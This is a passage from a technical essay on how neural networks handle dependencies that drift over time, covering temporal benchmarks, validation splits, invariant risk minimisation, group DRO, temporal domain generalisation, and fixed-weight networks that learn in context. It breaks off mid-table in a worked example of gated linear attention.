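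The mortality scores are AUC in percent, and the others are accuracy. The paper's abstract gives an average drop of 20%, but the drops in this table average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the held-out score. None of the 13 training methods that Yao and colleagues compared was consistently more robust than ordinary training.

Errors did not always grow with distance from the cutoff. On the yearbook portraits, networks were more accurate for 1991–1996 than for 1981–1986. Networks trained the ordinary way averaged 79.5% accuracy over the years after the cutoff, but 63.1% in the worst year. Yao and colleagues also ran a walk-forward version, in which they trained networks at each date and recorded the average and worst scores over the next few dates. Most of the results agreed with those from the fixed cutoff.

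The choice of split also affects which kind of model looks best. Rubachev and colleagues built the TabReD benchmark from eight industrial datasets, with tasks such as predicting house prices in Moscow or the time a restaurant needs to cook an order. They made three time-based splits and three random splits with the same numbers of examples, and averaged each model's results over 15 random seeds. Scores were generally worse on the time-based tests, and the ranking of the models changed. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, had a clear lead over neural networks on several datasets with random splits, but the lead shrank when the test data came from a later period. Rubachev and colleagues suspect that XGBoost had benefited from leakage between neighbouring dates, but they did not test this directly.

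A network's score can improve while the data drifts. On one loan-default dataset, a network's error rate fell as the test period went on, probably because the later cases were easier to predict. A network trained on data from those later months would have done even better. A steady score after deployment is therefore weak evidence that the dependencies have stayed the same.

*Drift Happens* extends the comparison to every pair of dates. Its "temporal drift matrix" has a row for each training cutoff and a column for each evaluation period. The diagonal contains scores on held-out data from the last training period, and the cells beyond it contain scores on later periods. The decay is the difference between the average diagonal score and the average later score.

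On yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013, the best convolutional networks scored about 92.8% on held-out images from their training period and lost almost 14 points on later years. A small fully connected network scored 69.3% and lost only 7.1 points. The paper concludes that the model with the best held-out score is often the least robust one. The convolutional networks did lose more accuracy, but they still scored about 79% on later years, compared with 62.3% for the small network. A developer who wanted correct answers should therefore have picked a convolutional network. At the longest gaps between training and test years, every model came close to chance, so the choice hardly mattered.

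Amazon reviews showed a similar pattern. Recurrent networks, which read a review word by word, had the lowest error in predicting its star rating at first, but their error rose the most over time. The error rose less for a simpler network that ignored word order. According to *Drift Happens*, the ranking reversed for reviews far enough in the future.

Steadiness on one task did not carry over to another. DeBERTa-v3, a language model whose weights stayed fixed under a small trainable layer, decayed less than any other model on the reviews. On research abstracts it lost 6.5 points, while the families of networks trained for the task lost around 3. These comparisons are limited because the networks differed in size as well as design, and the paper reports no significance tests. The average later score also gives the same weight to next year as to a year decades away, whereas a developer who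 retrains every year mainly needs the next-year scores, in the cells next to the diagonal.

### When random validation selects better models

An out-of-time test is the natural way to estimate future error, and it seems to follow that developers should also validate on their most recent data. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, found that this often gives worse models. They used the eight TabReD datasets and always tested on the same later period, so only the split of the earlier data changed. The benchmark's own protocol trains on the older part of that data and validates on the newer part. When Cai and Ye split it at random instead, the average result on the later test period improved for all eleven methods they tried, by 2.17% overall. (The percentages are relative gains in AUC for classification and relative reductions in error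 for regression.)

Cai and Ye trace the difference to two causes. The first is training lag, the time between the last training example and the test period. Validating on the newest data means the network never trains on the examples most likely to resemble the future. To isolate this effect, they kept the validation and test sets the same and moved only the training period closer to the test period. Results for three deep-learning methods improved by 1.62% on average. ModernNCA improved most; it predicts by looking up similar training examples, so it depends directly on having recent ones.

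The other cause is validation bias. Developers usually check a network on the validation set after each pass through the training data and keep the version with the best score. If the validation period comes right after the training period and the test period comes later, this selects a version that copes with a small shift, while the test involves a larger one. Cai and Ye kept the training and test sets the same but chose a validation set whose distance from the training data was closer to the test set's. This improved results by 0.59%.

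The evidence for training lag comes mostly from two datasets, Moscow house prices and the redemption of discount offers, which account for nearly all of the 1.62% average improvement. For house prices, the error fell by between 5% and 14%, depending on the method. On the other six datasets the average effect was close to zero, and temperature forecasts got slightly worse with all three methods. In the full comparison, a plain fully connected network gained 3.50% from the split that Cai and Ye eventually proposed, but more than half of that gain came from a loan-default dataset on which its AUC rose from 0.47, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, to 0.55.

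The proposed split trains on the newest data and validates on older data, which lies about as far before the training period as the test period lies after it. This removes the lag and still keeps a realistic amount of shift in validation. It assumes that moving back by some interval changes the data about as much as moving forward by the same interval. Cai and Ye support this with measurements showing that the difference between data from two dates depended largely on the interval between them. In a direct comparison, validating backwards instead of forwards reduced performance by 0.91%, which was less than the gain from removing the lag. The assumption failed worst for the house prices and discount offers, whose examples were very unevenly distributed over time.

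Across all eleven methods, the proposed split improved results by 2.18%, practically the same as the random split, but its scores were more stable. Their standard deviation was on average 17% higher than under the original protocol, while the random split raised it by 154%. Part of that gap arises because Cai and Ye's figure for the random split also includes differences between three separate random splits.

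A backward validation set can help choose a model, but its error can poorly predict the model's error on future data. In the reversal example, a model trained on years two to five has a coefficient of 0.4. Its error is 0.52 on year one, the validation year, and 1.80 on year six. Cai and Ye could compare their splits fairly only because they had a separate out-of-time test set. A developer who uses their split or a random one also needs such a test set.

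### Adding the date as an input

Cai and Ye also asked whether their networks were using the time patterns in the data. On an insurance dataset with weekly and yearly cycles, the internal features of a fully connected network distinguished weekdays from weekends but had lost the yearly cycle and the trend. The researchers therefore supplied the date t as an extra input, in the form of waves:

sin(2πkt/T) and cos(2πkt/T), for k = 1, 2, … up to a chosen limit

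Here T is the length of a cycle, and the model uses cycles of a day, a week, a month and a year. Adding up enough of these waves can approximate any continuous pattern that repeats every T. A small trainable layer learns how to combine them. The standardised date can also be included as an input, which lets the network represent a steady trend.

This time embedding improved results by 1.31% for the plain network, 0.30% for ModernNCA and 0.01% for a network that already transformed its numerical inputs in a similar way. The simpler method of supplying the date as a single number reduced performance by 0.05% on average, and splitting it into year, month, day, hour, minute and second reduced it by 0.39%.

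Cai and Ye describe the embedding as adaptive because the network can apply different rules at different times after deployment. Its weights stay fixed, and the date works like the marker m in the four-unit network. The network can therefore follow changes that repeat with the calendar or continue a trend from the training data. But training on four years with a correlation of 0.8 gives it no basis for connecting the fifth year's date with a correlation of −0.8.

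### Equal scores, different behaviour

Validation cannot distinguish between models that predict the held-out data equally well. Shah and colleagues built images that each combine a digit and a vehicle. A network that used only the digit and one that used only the vehicle would both classify ordinary held-out images perfectly, but shuffling the digits across images would reduce only the first network's accuracy.

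Researchers call a problem underspecified when the training data and the held-out score do not determine which of many functions a network will compute. The result then depends on details that look unimportant, such as the random starting weights or the order of the training examples, and on the bias toward simple features. More held-out data of the same kind doesn't help, because the functions would still agree on it. Data in which two usually correlated cues disagree would distinguish these functions, but someone first has to suspect that a network might be relying on the wrong cue.

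The Wild-Time results suggest that two runs of the same code can score almost the same in validation and differ by several points on data from a few years later. The three training runs for each task differed only in their random seed. In predicting deaths in hospital, their scores had a standard deviation of 0.59 points on held-out records from the training years and 8.96 points on later records. The spread was larger on later data in all six tasks, though three runs give only a rough estimate of it. Rubachev and colleagues used 15 seeds and also found that scores generally varied more on time-based test sets than on random ones. Part of the extra variation could come from later data being harder, which would make small differences between networks affect scores more.

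### Does a better held-out score mean a better model later?

Models with higher accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution are often more accurate on shifted data too. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared the two accuracies across many models. They were strongly correlated on variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard image collections, and on satellite images and wildlife photographs. The pattern held across architectures, training set sizes and lengths of training. Miller's later thesis covers more than 100,000 models and 60 shifts, and the relation was close to a straight line for most of the shifts.

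If that relation holds, a random held-out set is good for choosing a model but bad for estimating its error after the shift. All the models lose accuracy, but the one that was best before the shift tends to remain the best. The yearbook results in *Drift Happens* fit this description better than the paper's own summary implies. The best convolutional networks beat the small fully connected network by about 23 points in held-out accuracy and about 17 points on later data, so they lose more but remain more accurate.

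The correlation is empirical and has exceptions. Miller and colleagues found it weaker for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 images and for a dataset of tissue slides from different hospitals. Using a model of normally distributed data, they show that how a shift changes the covariances can affect how closely the two accuracies are related.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which carry no useful information about the target, can be enough to make the correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy after a shift negative. They prove a lower bound on the shifted error for linear classifiers under such conditions, and report that shortcuts can produce the same effect. The reversal example is an extreme version. While the proxy's correlation with the target is 0.8, raising the proxy's coefficient from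 0 to 0.4 to 0.8 lowers the error from 1 to 0.52 to 0.36. After the reversal, the same three models have errors of 1, 1.80 and 2.92. Every improvement in the held-out score came from relying more on the proxy, so selecting the model by that score gives the one with the largest error after the reversal.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) offers developers a way to estimate accuracy on shifted data before they have the correct answers for it. The method measures how often pairs of networks give the same prediction. When networks' accuracy on familiar and shifted data falls on a line, their agreement tends to fall on a similar line, so developers can fit the agreement line and use it to estimate the accuracy line.

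Estimating accuracy from the networks' agreement works only if agreement changes when accuracy does. In the reversal example, the inputs have the same distribution before and after, so any two models agree as often as before even though they make more errors. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of methods for predicting performance under distribution shift, found that current methods failed on datasets where a strong spurious correlation defined the subgroups. As a check, the researchers applied five of the methods to the separate categories of an image dataset, which were subgroups without such a correlation. The predicted and actual performance rankings matched reasonably well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

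## Training fixed weights to rely on stable dependencies

A network can avoid using a changing dependency instead of following it. Fixed weights are enough if its predictions rely only on dependencies that stay the same.

To find such dependencies, researchers divide the training data into environments, such as hospitals, countries or years, and check which dependencies hold in all of them. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, point out that developers usually throw this information away when they shuffle their data. Their first example has three equations, which also fit the ice-cream seller. Hot weather raises sales, and sales raise the number of wrappers in nearby bins:

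- temperature = noise with variance σ²
- sales = temperature + noise with variance σ²
- wrappers = sales + noise with variance 1

Let σ² be 10 in one town and 20 in another. The best linear coefficients for predicting sales are then:

| Inputs | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 1 | 1 |
| Wrappers | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Both | 0.09 on temperature, 0.91 on wrappers | 0.05 on temperature, 0.95 on wrappers |

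Only the model that uses temperature alone has the same coefficient in both towns. A model trained in the ordinary way on the pooled data would rely almost entirely on the wrappers, which track sales more closely. The small difference between 0.91 and 0.95 is the only sign in the training data that the dependency between wrappers and sales isn't stable. It could change far more if, for example, the council started emptying the bins at noon.

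### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this comparison into a statistical test. As in the structural causal models described earlier, a target's distribution given all its direct causes stays the same when only other variables change. Their method therefore goes through every subset S of the inputs and tests whether one equation fits all environments:

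Y = γᵀX_S + ε, with the same γ and the same distribution of ε everywhere

The method discards the subsets that fail and keeps only the variables that appear in every surviving subset. The researcher chooses the probability, such as 95%, that the true set of direct causes survives. If it does, every variable the method keeps is a direct cause. The method can still miss direct causes. If the environments are all alike, for example, even the empty subset survives, so the method keeps nothing.

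Peters and colleagues applied the method to data from normal yeast cells and from yeast cells in which experimenters had disabled a gene. The activity of one gene varied much more in the altered cells. Once they took a second gene's activity into account, they found no significant difference between the two kinds of cell, so the second gene was a plausible cause of the first gene's activity.

Researchers using this method need to know which environment each example came from, but not what changed there. They also need records of the relevant causes, but for images the recorded variables are pixels, which are rarely causes. The number of subsets doubles with each additional variable. The method also fails on the ice-cream example, where all four subsets fail because the noise in sales has a different variance in each town.

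### Invariant risk minimisation and Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a method that could learn stable features from pixels and tolerate changes in noise. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) splits a network into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. With R_e as the expected loss in environment e, the objective is:

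minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), subject to w being the best classifier on top of Φ in every environment

In other words, retraining w on any one environment alone would not lower the loss there. This is hard to solve exactly, because every constraint contains a training problem of its own. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraint with a penalty:

minimise Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ (dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

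Φ outputs the prediction itself, and w is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. The derivative shows whether scaling all predictions up or down slightly would lower the loss in environment e. If Φ predicts from wrappers alone, the best multiplier differs between the two towns, so the penalty can't be zero. If Φ predicts from temperature with coefficient 1, both derivatives are zero. λ sets how much the penalty counts. IRM needs an environment label for each training example, but it doesn't need a list of suspected shortcuts or data from the future environment.

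Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, which they made from a standard collection of handwritten digits. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They flipped the labels of a random quarter of the images, so a classifier that uses only the shape of the digit can reach at most 75% accuracy. They also coloured each image red or green. The colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

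| Method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75 | 75 |

Predicting from colour alone gives 85% accuracy in training and 10% in the test, so the ordinarily trained network relied mainly on colour. Compared with ordinary training, IRM lowered training accuracy by 17 points and raised test accuracy by 50 points. Its results were fairly close to those of the network trained without colour information.

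### Group robustness and Waterbirds

When developers already suspect a particular shortcut, they can use that knowledge directly. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the training data into groups, one for each combination of label and shortcut. Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average:

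minimise over the weights: max_g R_g

During training, the algorithm keeps a multiplier for each group and raises it when that group's loss is high. It scales each example's weight update by its group's multiplier. This protects against any change in how common the groups are, because the average error over a mixture of groups can't exceed the error of the worst one. The algorithm requires a group label for every training example, but not for the examples the network processes after training.

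To make the Waterbirds dataset, Sagawa and colleagues pasted photographs of birds onto pictures of land or water. Waterbirds usually appear on water and landbirds on land. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.0 | 63.7 |
| Sampling all groups equally often | 95.1 | 88.0 |
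| Group DRO | 93.5 | 91.4 |

Equal sampling achieved most of the gain here, but it is less dependable than group DRO. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, equal sampling lowered worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 64.8%, while group DRO raised it to 77.7%.

Group DRO works only if something stops the network from fitting the training data perfectly. A large network can reach almost zero loss on every training example, which leaves group DRO almost no worst-group loss to reduce. On a dataset of celebrity faces, group DRO and ordinary training both had 41.1% worst-group test accuracy when the network fit the training data this closely. With a strong penalty on large weights, group DRO reached 86.7%, while ordinary training fell to 37.8%.

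The group labels matter just as much. In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), group DRO with complete labels reached 83% accuracy on the minority groups of Waterbirds, compared with 60% for ordinary training. When many labels were missing, it did no better than ordinary training. Even complete labels don't protect against every change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within a minority group, and the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods dropped notably. The paper's own method held up better, but it too relies on an assumption about how far a group can shift.

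### A comparison with well-tuned ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared IRM, group DRO and six other methods with carefully tuned ordinary training. Their test suite, DomainBed, contains seven image datasets, each divided into environments such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They trained 45,900 networks, always leaving one environment out for testing. When they selected models on held-out data from the training environments, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy, IRM 66.0%, group DRO 65.5% and the best method 67.2%. Under each of their three selection criteria, no method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average.

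These averages mostly measure performance under covariate shift. As Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note, in six of the seven datasets the environment changes how the images look but probably not which label is correct for a given image. The dependency itself changes only in Colored MNIST, where IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%, averaged over the three possible test environments. IRM had a clear advantage, 70.2% against 58.5%, only when the researchers chose its settings with data from the test environment, which a developer doesn't have before the change happens.

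*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports separate scores for the environment with reversed colours: 21.1% for ordinary training, 21.5% for IRM, 21.2% for group DRO and 59.9% for the paper's own method. Group DRO's failure is easy to explain if the groups were the environments. Colour is right at least 80% of the time in both training environments and shape only 75%, so using colour gives better results even in the worst training environment. Grouping by label and colour would have penalised reliance on colour, because predictions based on colour alone are always wrong in two of the four groups. Model selection can defeat IRM for a similar reason, since a network that uses colour scores better on a validation set from the training environments.

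Later theory may explain why ordinary training performs well. In *Finding lost DG*, Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022) derived a bound on error in an unseen environment that depends on the model's complexity. They conjecture that methods differ largely because of how they balance training error against complexity. They recommend ordinary training with regularisation, which limits complexity, and choose the strength of the regularisation by leaving out one training environment at a time. This selection rule did worse than ordinary validation in the DomainBed comparison, mostly because of Colored MNIST, where it reduced the accuracy of ordinary training from 52.0% to 34.2%.

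*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that penalties such as IRM's raise the training error so much that they hurt performance everywhere. It therefore minimises the penalty only among solutions that minimise the training error. That may help under covariate shift, but on Colored MNIST it would seem to exclude the stable solution, which is about 10 points less accurate on the training data than a solution that uses colour.

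### When IRM fails

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski worked out when IRM finds the stable predictor. In their model, the input combines stable features, whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, with d changing features, whose averages for each label differ between environments. They assume unlimited data from each environment, so there is no sampling error.

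If the input is a linear mixture of these features and the network is also linear, IRM's objective yields the stable predictor only when there are more than d training environments. With fewer, a combination of changing features can look stable. Take two cues with independent noise of variance 1. For positive examples, they average 2 and 1 in the first environment, and 1 and 2 in the second. For negative examples, the signs are reversed. Each cue's relation to the label changes, but the sum of the cues averages 3 for positive examples in both environments and has the same best coefficient. Using the sum satisfies IRM's constraint and lowers the training loss. In a third environment where the cues average −1 and −2 for positive examples, the sum points to the wrong label.

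Colored MNIST was a favourable case because it had two training environments and only one shortcut. Photographs may contain dozens of changing cues, and developers rarely have dozens of training environments.

For nonlinear networks, even training on many environments may not help unless they cover nearly the full range of possible environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only stable features on inputs close to the training environments and all features elsewhere. Its IRM penalty is almost zero, and it gives the same outputs as the stable predictor on nearly all the training data. In a sufficiently different environment, it behaves like an ordinarily trained network, and its accuracy can be close to zero if the correlations reverse there. The proof shows that IRM's objective does not rule out such a network, but it does not show that training would find one.

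IRMv1 also has problems because it replaces the constraint with a penalty. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reversed the roles in Colored MNIST, making colour the stable cue and the digit the changing one. The reversed problem is the same in the abstract, but IRMv1 failed most visibly on it.

### What a stable predictor gives up

A changing dependency can carry a lot of information, and a stable predictor has to ignore it. Suppose that in the first ice-cream town the council starts sending cleaners on busy days, so that high sales now mean fewer wrappers: wrappers = −sales + noise with variance 1. The mean squared errors in predicting sales are:

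| Predictor | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | 10 | 10 |
| Temperature and wrappers, old coefficients | 0.91 | 70.3 |
| Temperature and wrappers, refitted coefficients | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The stable predictor avoids the error of 70.3, but before the change its error is eleven times the lowest achievable error. If the relation is reversed less than 13% of the time, the old coefficients still give a lower average error than temperature alone. A seller who could go bankrupt in one bad month may prefer the stable predictor anyway.

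IRM also loses useful information in Colored MNIST. It discards colour because the relation between colour and label varies. In the test environment, however, a predictor that read the colours in reverse would be right 90% of the time, while one that used shape would be right at most 75% of the time.

Sometimes no useful stable predictor exists. In the earlier reversal example, the only stable predictor ignores the proxy and so loses all the information it carries. Training for stability also can't help when the target's relation to its causes changes, as when Parliament amends the tax law. IRM's causal theory allows the noise in the target to vary, but not the target's expected value given its causes.

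### Low regret and causal models

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that performs well under a large set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates the data. A shift is an intervention on that process, such as a change in the distribution of a feature or a hidden variable. Performing well means keeping regret, the gap between the agent's results and the best possible under each shift, below a bound. For an optimal agent, the learned model is exact. The proof recovers the model from how the agent's decisions vary with the shift. Researchers already knew the converse, that a causal model is enough to find a policy with low regret.

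Low regret is a stricter requirement than stability. In the ice-cream town, the predictor that uses only temperature performs equally well before and after the council's intervention, but its error is about 9 above the best possible both times. A predictor could reduce this gap only by using how wrappers depend on sales under each arrangement for cleaning the bins.

In the theorem, the agent's policy takes the shift as an input, much as the four-unit network from earlier received a marker for the current regime. The theorem therefore does not show that a network can detect a changed dependency from its observations. It also requires low regret over a large set of shifts, so success under only a few does not imply that a network has learned a causal model.

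### Extrapolating along a trend

If a dependency has moved steadily in one direction, developers can try to predict where it will be next. Researchers call this temporal domain generalisation. The data come from a series of dated periods, and the model has to work in a later period from which it has seen nothing. *FreKoo++* (2026) distinguishes methods that train one model for the next period from methods that learn a function θ(t), which supplies the parameters for any future date t:

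prediction = g(x; θ(t))

DRAIN, from *Temporal Domain Generalization with Drift-Aware Dynamic Neural Networks* (2022), is one such method. It models the periods in sequence, using a recurrent network to generate the predictor's parameters. The paper reports that DRAIN clearly outperformed earlier methods on datasets about electricity, house prices and household appliances.

Forecasting every weight is impractical for large networks. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) argues that earlier methods need more computing resources as the number of parameters grows, and that they require data with precise dates. It studies ways to estimate future weights from saved past versions of models with 70 million to 770 million parameters. The method in *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging* (2025) forecasts only how to average several expert models.

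Extrapolation can work very well when the trend continues. *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* (2026) tested a method called LoTiC on two interleaved clouds of points that rotated by 18 degrees each period. After training on 15 periods, LoTiC classified the points in the next five with over 97% accuracy. However, the rotation was the same at every step, and according to the paper, real benchmarks typically have no known path like this.

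*Prompting-based Temporal Domain Generalization* (2023) reports less impressive results over three successive future periods. The largest version of DRAIN, with 254 million parameters, had an error of 3.61 in the first period, 6.69 in the second and 6.70 in the third. The paper's own method had about the same errors with only 94,000 parameters. An ordinary transformer of similar size had errors of 4.42, 7.19 and 7.43. Both temporal methods had lower errors than the transformer in all three periods, but their errors also rose sharply after the first.

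A model with parameters θ(t) is still a fixed function of the input and the date, like the networks to which Cai and Ye added a time embedding. Nothing that happens after training can alter the path of θ(t). Suppose a proxy's correlation with the target, and so its best coefficient, falls from 0.8 to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 over four years. The excess error in year five depends on whether the decline continues:

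| Coefficient used in year five | Correlation falls to 0 | Correlation recovers to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, fitted to all four years | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 0.2, from year four | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0, from the trend | 0 | 0.16 |

Following the trend is the best choice if the decline continues and the worst if it reverses. If the correlation rises to 0.6 in year six, the trend gives a coefficient of −0.2 and an excess error of 0.64. The first four years are the same in both cases, so unless they contain an early sign of the reversal, no training method can distinguish the two without data from year five.

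## How a network with fixed weights can adapt through recent examples and internal state

A network whose weights no longer change can still use data from year five if it receives them as input. Its weights must then encode a procedure for learning from those data, and the network must store the result outside its weights.

### A learning rule inside the weights

Take a forecaster that predicts ax from a single input x. When the correct target y arrives, a standard learning rule adjusts the coefficient a:

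new a = a + η(y − ax)x

The learning rate η sets the size of the correction. With a = 0.8, x = 1, y = −0.8 and η = 0.1, the forecast is 1.6 too high, so a drops to 0.64.

In an ordinary network a is a weight, and a separate training program applies the rule. But the rule is only arithmetic, and a network can do arithmetic too. Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001), in *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, convert a connection and its learning rule into a network with fixed weights in four steps:

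1. Start with an ordinary connection and a rule that computes its new weight from the old weight, the signals at its two ends and the error.
2. Replace the rule with a small network that approximates it. A loop feeds the output back in at the next step, so that the old value is available when the rule needs it.
3. Replace the connection with a unit that multiplies the incoming signal by the number in the loop.
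4. If the design allows only ordinary units, replace the multiplying unit with a small network that does the same job.

The coefficient is now an activation, part of the network's internal state. The remaining weights encode the rule and never change. If the relation between x and y reverses, the coefficient in the loop moves from 0.8 towards −0.8, and the forecasts change with it.

The idea goes back to Cotter and Conwell (1990), who proved in *Fixed-weight networks can learn* that recurrent networks, which contain loops of this kind, can approximate the algorithms that adjust the weights of other networks. The theorem covered most of the networks and learning algorithms then in use. They concluded that a system can show learning behaviour without changing its connections.

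Younger, Conwell and Cotter (1999), in *Fixed-weight on-line learning*, designed four such networks. Two of them had backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to correct each weight, built into their fixed weights. All four learned functions from both Boolean and continuous sets. Most of their weights tolerated small errors, but the loops that stored information had to be accurate to 0.5%, probably because errors in a loop compound. A loop that multiplies its content by 0.995 at each step instead of 1 loses half of it after about 138 steps. A controlled leak of this kind is useful when the relation drifts, although it is a defect when the relation is constant.

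### Training a network to learn

Designing a learning rule by hand and building it into a network is laborious. Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001), in *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, used training to find the rule instead. They generated many sequences of examples, each from a different function. At every step, the network received the current input and the correct target for the previous input, and had to predict the current target. It did not receive the current target, which it could have copied. The training loss included the error at every step, so training favoured weights that let the network work out a new function quickly. Researchers call this approach meta-learning.

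Of the recurrent networks tested, only the long short-term memory (LSTM) succeeded. Its memory cells have loops with a weight of exactly 1, and gates that control when new information enters. After training, with its weights fixed, an LSTM with 5,373 weights could learn a new quadratic function of two inputs from about 35 examples. Another could learn any of the sixteen Boolean functions of two inputs within about ten examples. Its error peaked each time the function changed, then fell rapidly.

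Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell examined the memory cells, which held the internal state, and found that the Boolean learner identified the sixteen functions with a four-digit binary code. For a family of functions with three adjustable parameters, the cells held three continuous values.

The length of the training sequences also affected how quickly the network learned. For the three-parameter functions, it needed about 10 examples if it had trained on 64 examples of each function, but about 50 if it had trained on 1,000. The first few errors matter less in a long sequence, so training produces a slower and more exact procedure. A network trained on rare changes may therefore be slow to follow frequent ones.

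These experiments test how fast a network learns a new relation, but not whether it can detect that the old one has ended. Hochreiter and colleagues gave each function its own sequence and reset the network after each sequence, whereas a real stream of data comes without resets.

Two 2016 papers, *Learning to reinforcement learn* by Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues and *RL²* by Duan, Schulman and colleagues, took the same approach to reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards instead of correct answers. Their recurrent networks received the previous action and its reward as inputs. After training on many related tasks, a network could explore a new task and improve at it with its weights fixed. This is called meta-reinforcement learning.

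### Fixed weights against changing connections

*Evolving Adaptive Neural Networks with and without Adaptive Synapses* (Stanley, Bryant and Miikkulainen, 2003) used a simulated robot to test whether a network whose connections can change during a task adapts better than one whose connections are fixed. Each trial put eight items in a field, either all food or all poison. The robot could find out which they were only by eating one, which produced a brief pleasure or pain signal. The best policy is to eat everything in a food trial and to stop after the first item in a poison trial.

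The researchers used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the high-scoring networks in a population and varies them. In one set of runs, evolution set the structure and the weights, and the weights stayed fixed during a trial. In the other, it could also give connections a local learning rule, which strengthened or weakened them according to the activity at both ends. Both kinds of network could have loops.

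| | Fixed weights | Changing connections |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that solved the task | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Generations allowed | 350 | 500 |
| Generations needed by the best run | 250 | 350 |

The typical fixed-weight solution was very simple. The output for turning left had a strong connection back to itself, which kept it active until the pain sensor switched it off. The robot then turned away from the food and drove to a wall, where there was no food. After the researchers removed all the hidden units, the robot could still do the task, but less accurately. The solutions in networks with changing connections were more complicated and relied on changes throughout the network.

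Stanley and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the search, since learning rules add parameters that evolution has to set. The gap between five successes and three could easily be chance, but even one success by a fixed-weight network shows that the task didn't require changing connections. The task was also an easy test of memory, because the robot had to retain only one fact, whether it had received a pain signal. A network that follows a drifting coefficient has to keep updating its estimate.

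### Attention as a regression that forgets

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, can do this kind of revision. A transformer processes a sequence of items, and its attention layers combine information from earlier items with the current one. For each item i, fixed weights compute three lists of numbers: a key k_i, a value v_i and a query q_i. In linear attention, a simplified version, the output for item n is the sum of the values so far, each multiplied by the match between its key and the current query:

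Σ v_i (k_iᵀ q_n) = (Σ v_i k_iᵀ) q_n

The bracket on the right does not contain the query. The network can therefore keep it as a running total, a matrix S, and doesn't need to store the items themselves. Gated linear attention multiplies the old total by a forgetting factor λ before adding the next item:

S_i = λS_(i−1) + v_i k_iᵀ

At λ = 1 this is ordinary linear attention. Below 1, every item loses influence as new ones arrive.

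Qin, Jiang and Zhu (2026), in *Learning to Adapt*, worked out what such a layer does when a dependency drifts. In their model the target is linear in the inputs, but the coefficients change at every step:

y_i = b_iᵀx_i, with b_i = γb_(i−1) + e_i

The number γ, at most 1, sets how much of the old coefficients is kept, and e_i is a random change. Each item in the sequence is a pair (x_i, y_i), except that the last contains the new input x_(n+1) and a zero in place of the unknown target.

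Qin and colleagues prove that, for γ below 1, training reaches the best weights that a single layer can have. The proof assumes unlimited training sequences, infinitely small training steps and a suitable starting point. Apart from fixed scaling, the trained layer uses the inputs as keys and the targets as values, so the part of S that matters is

S_n = y_n x_nᵀ + λy_(n−1)x_(n−1)ᵀ + λ²y_(n−2)x_(n−2)ᵀ + …

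and the prediction is S_n M x_(n+1), where M is a fixed matrix.

This is close to a regression that gives recent examples more weight. Such a regression picks the coefficients b that minimise Σ λ^(n−i)(y_i − bᵀx_i)². Setting the derivative to zero gives

b = A⁻¹c, where A = Σ λ^(n−i) x_i x_iᵀ and c = Σ λ^(n−i) x_i y_i

It is the earlier formula for w*, with recency-weighted sums in place of the covariances. The layer computes c exactly, because S_n is c written as a row, but it replaces A⁻¹ with a fixed matrix M, fitted during training to suit typical inputs. If all the inputs doubled in size after training and the true coefficients stayed the same, c would become four times as large. A full regression would correct for this through A⁻¹, but because M is fixed, the layer's implied coefficients would be four times too big.

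### When a slope reverses

A noiseless example with one input shows how much the forgetting factor matters. Let x always be 1 or −1, so that x² = 1, and let y = x for 100 examples and y = −x from then on. Every old example then adds 1 to the total, every new one subtracts 1, and fading multiplies each contribution by λ at every step. Dividing the total by the sum of the fading weights gives the estimated slope. After m new examples it is

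[λ^m(2 − λ^100) − 1] / (1 − λ^(100+m)) for λ below 1, and (100 − m)/(100 + m) for λ = 1

| New examples since the reversal | Estimated slope, λ = 0.9 | Estimated slope, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
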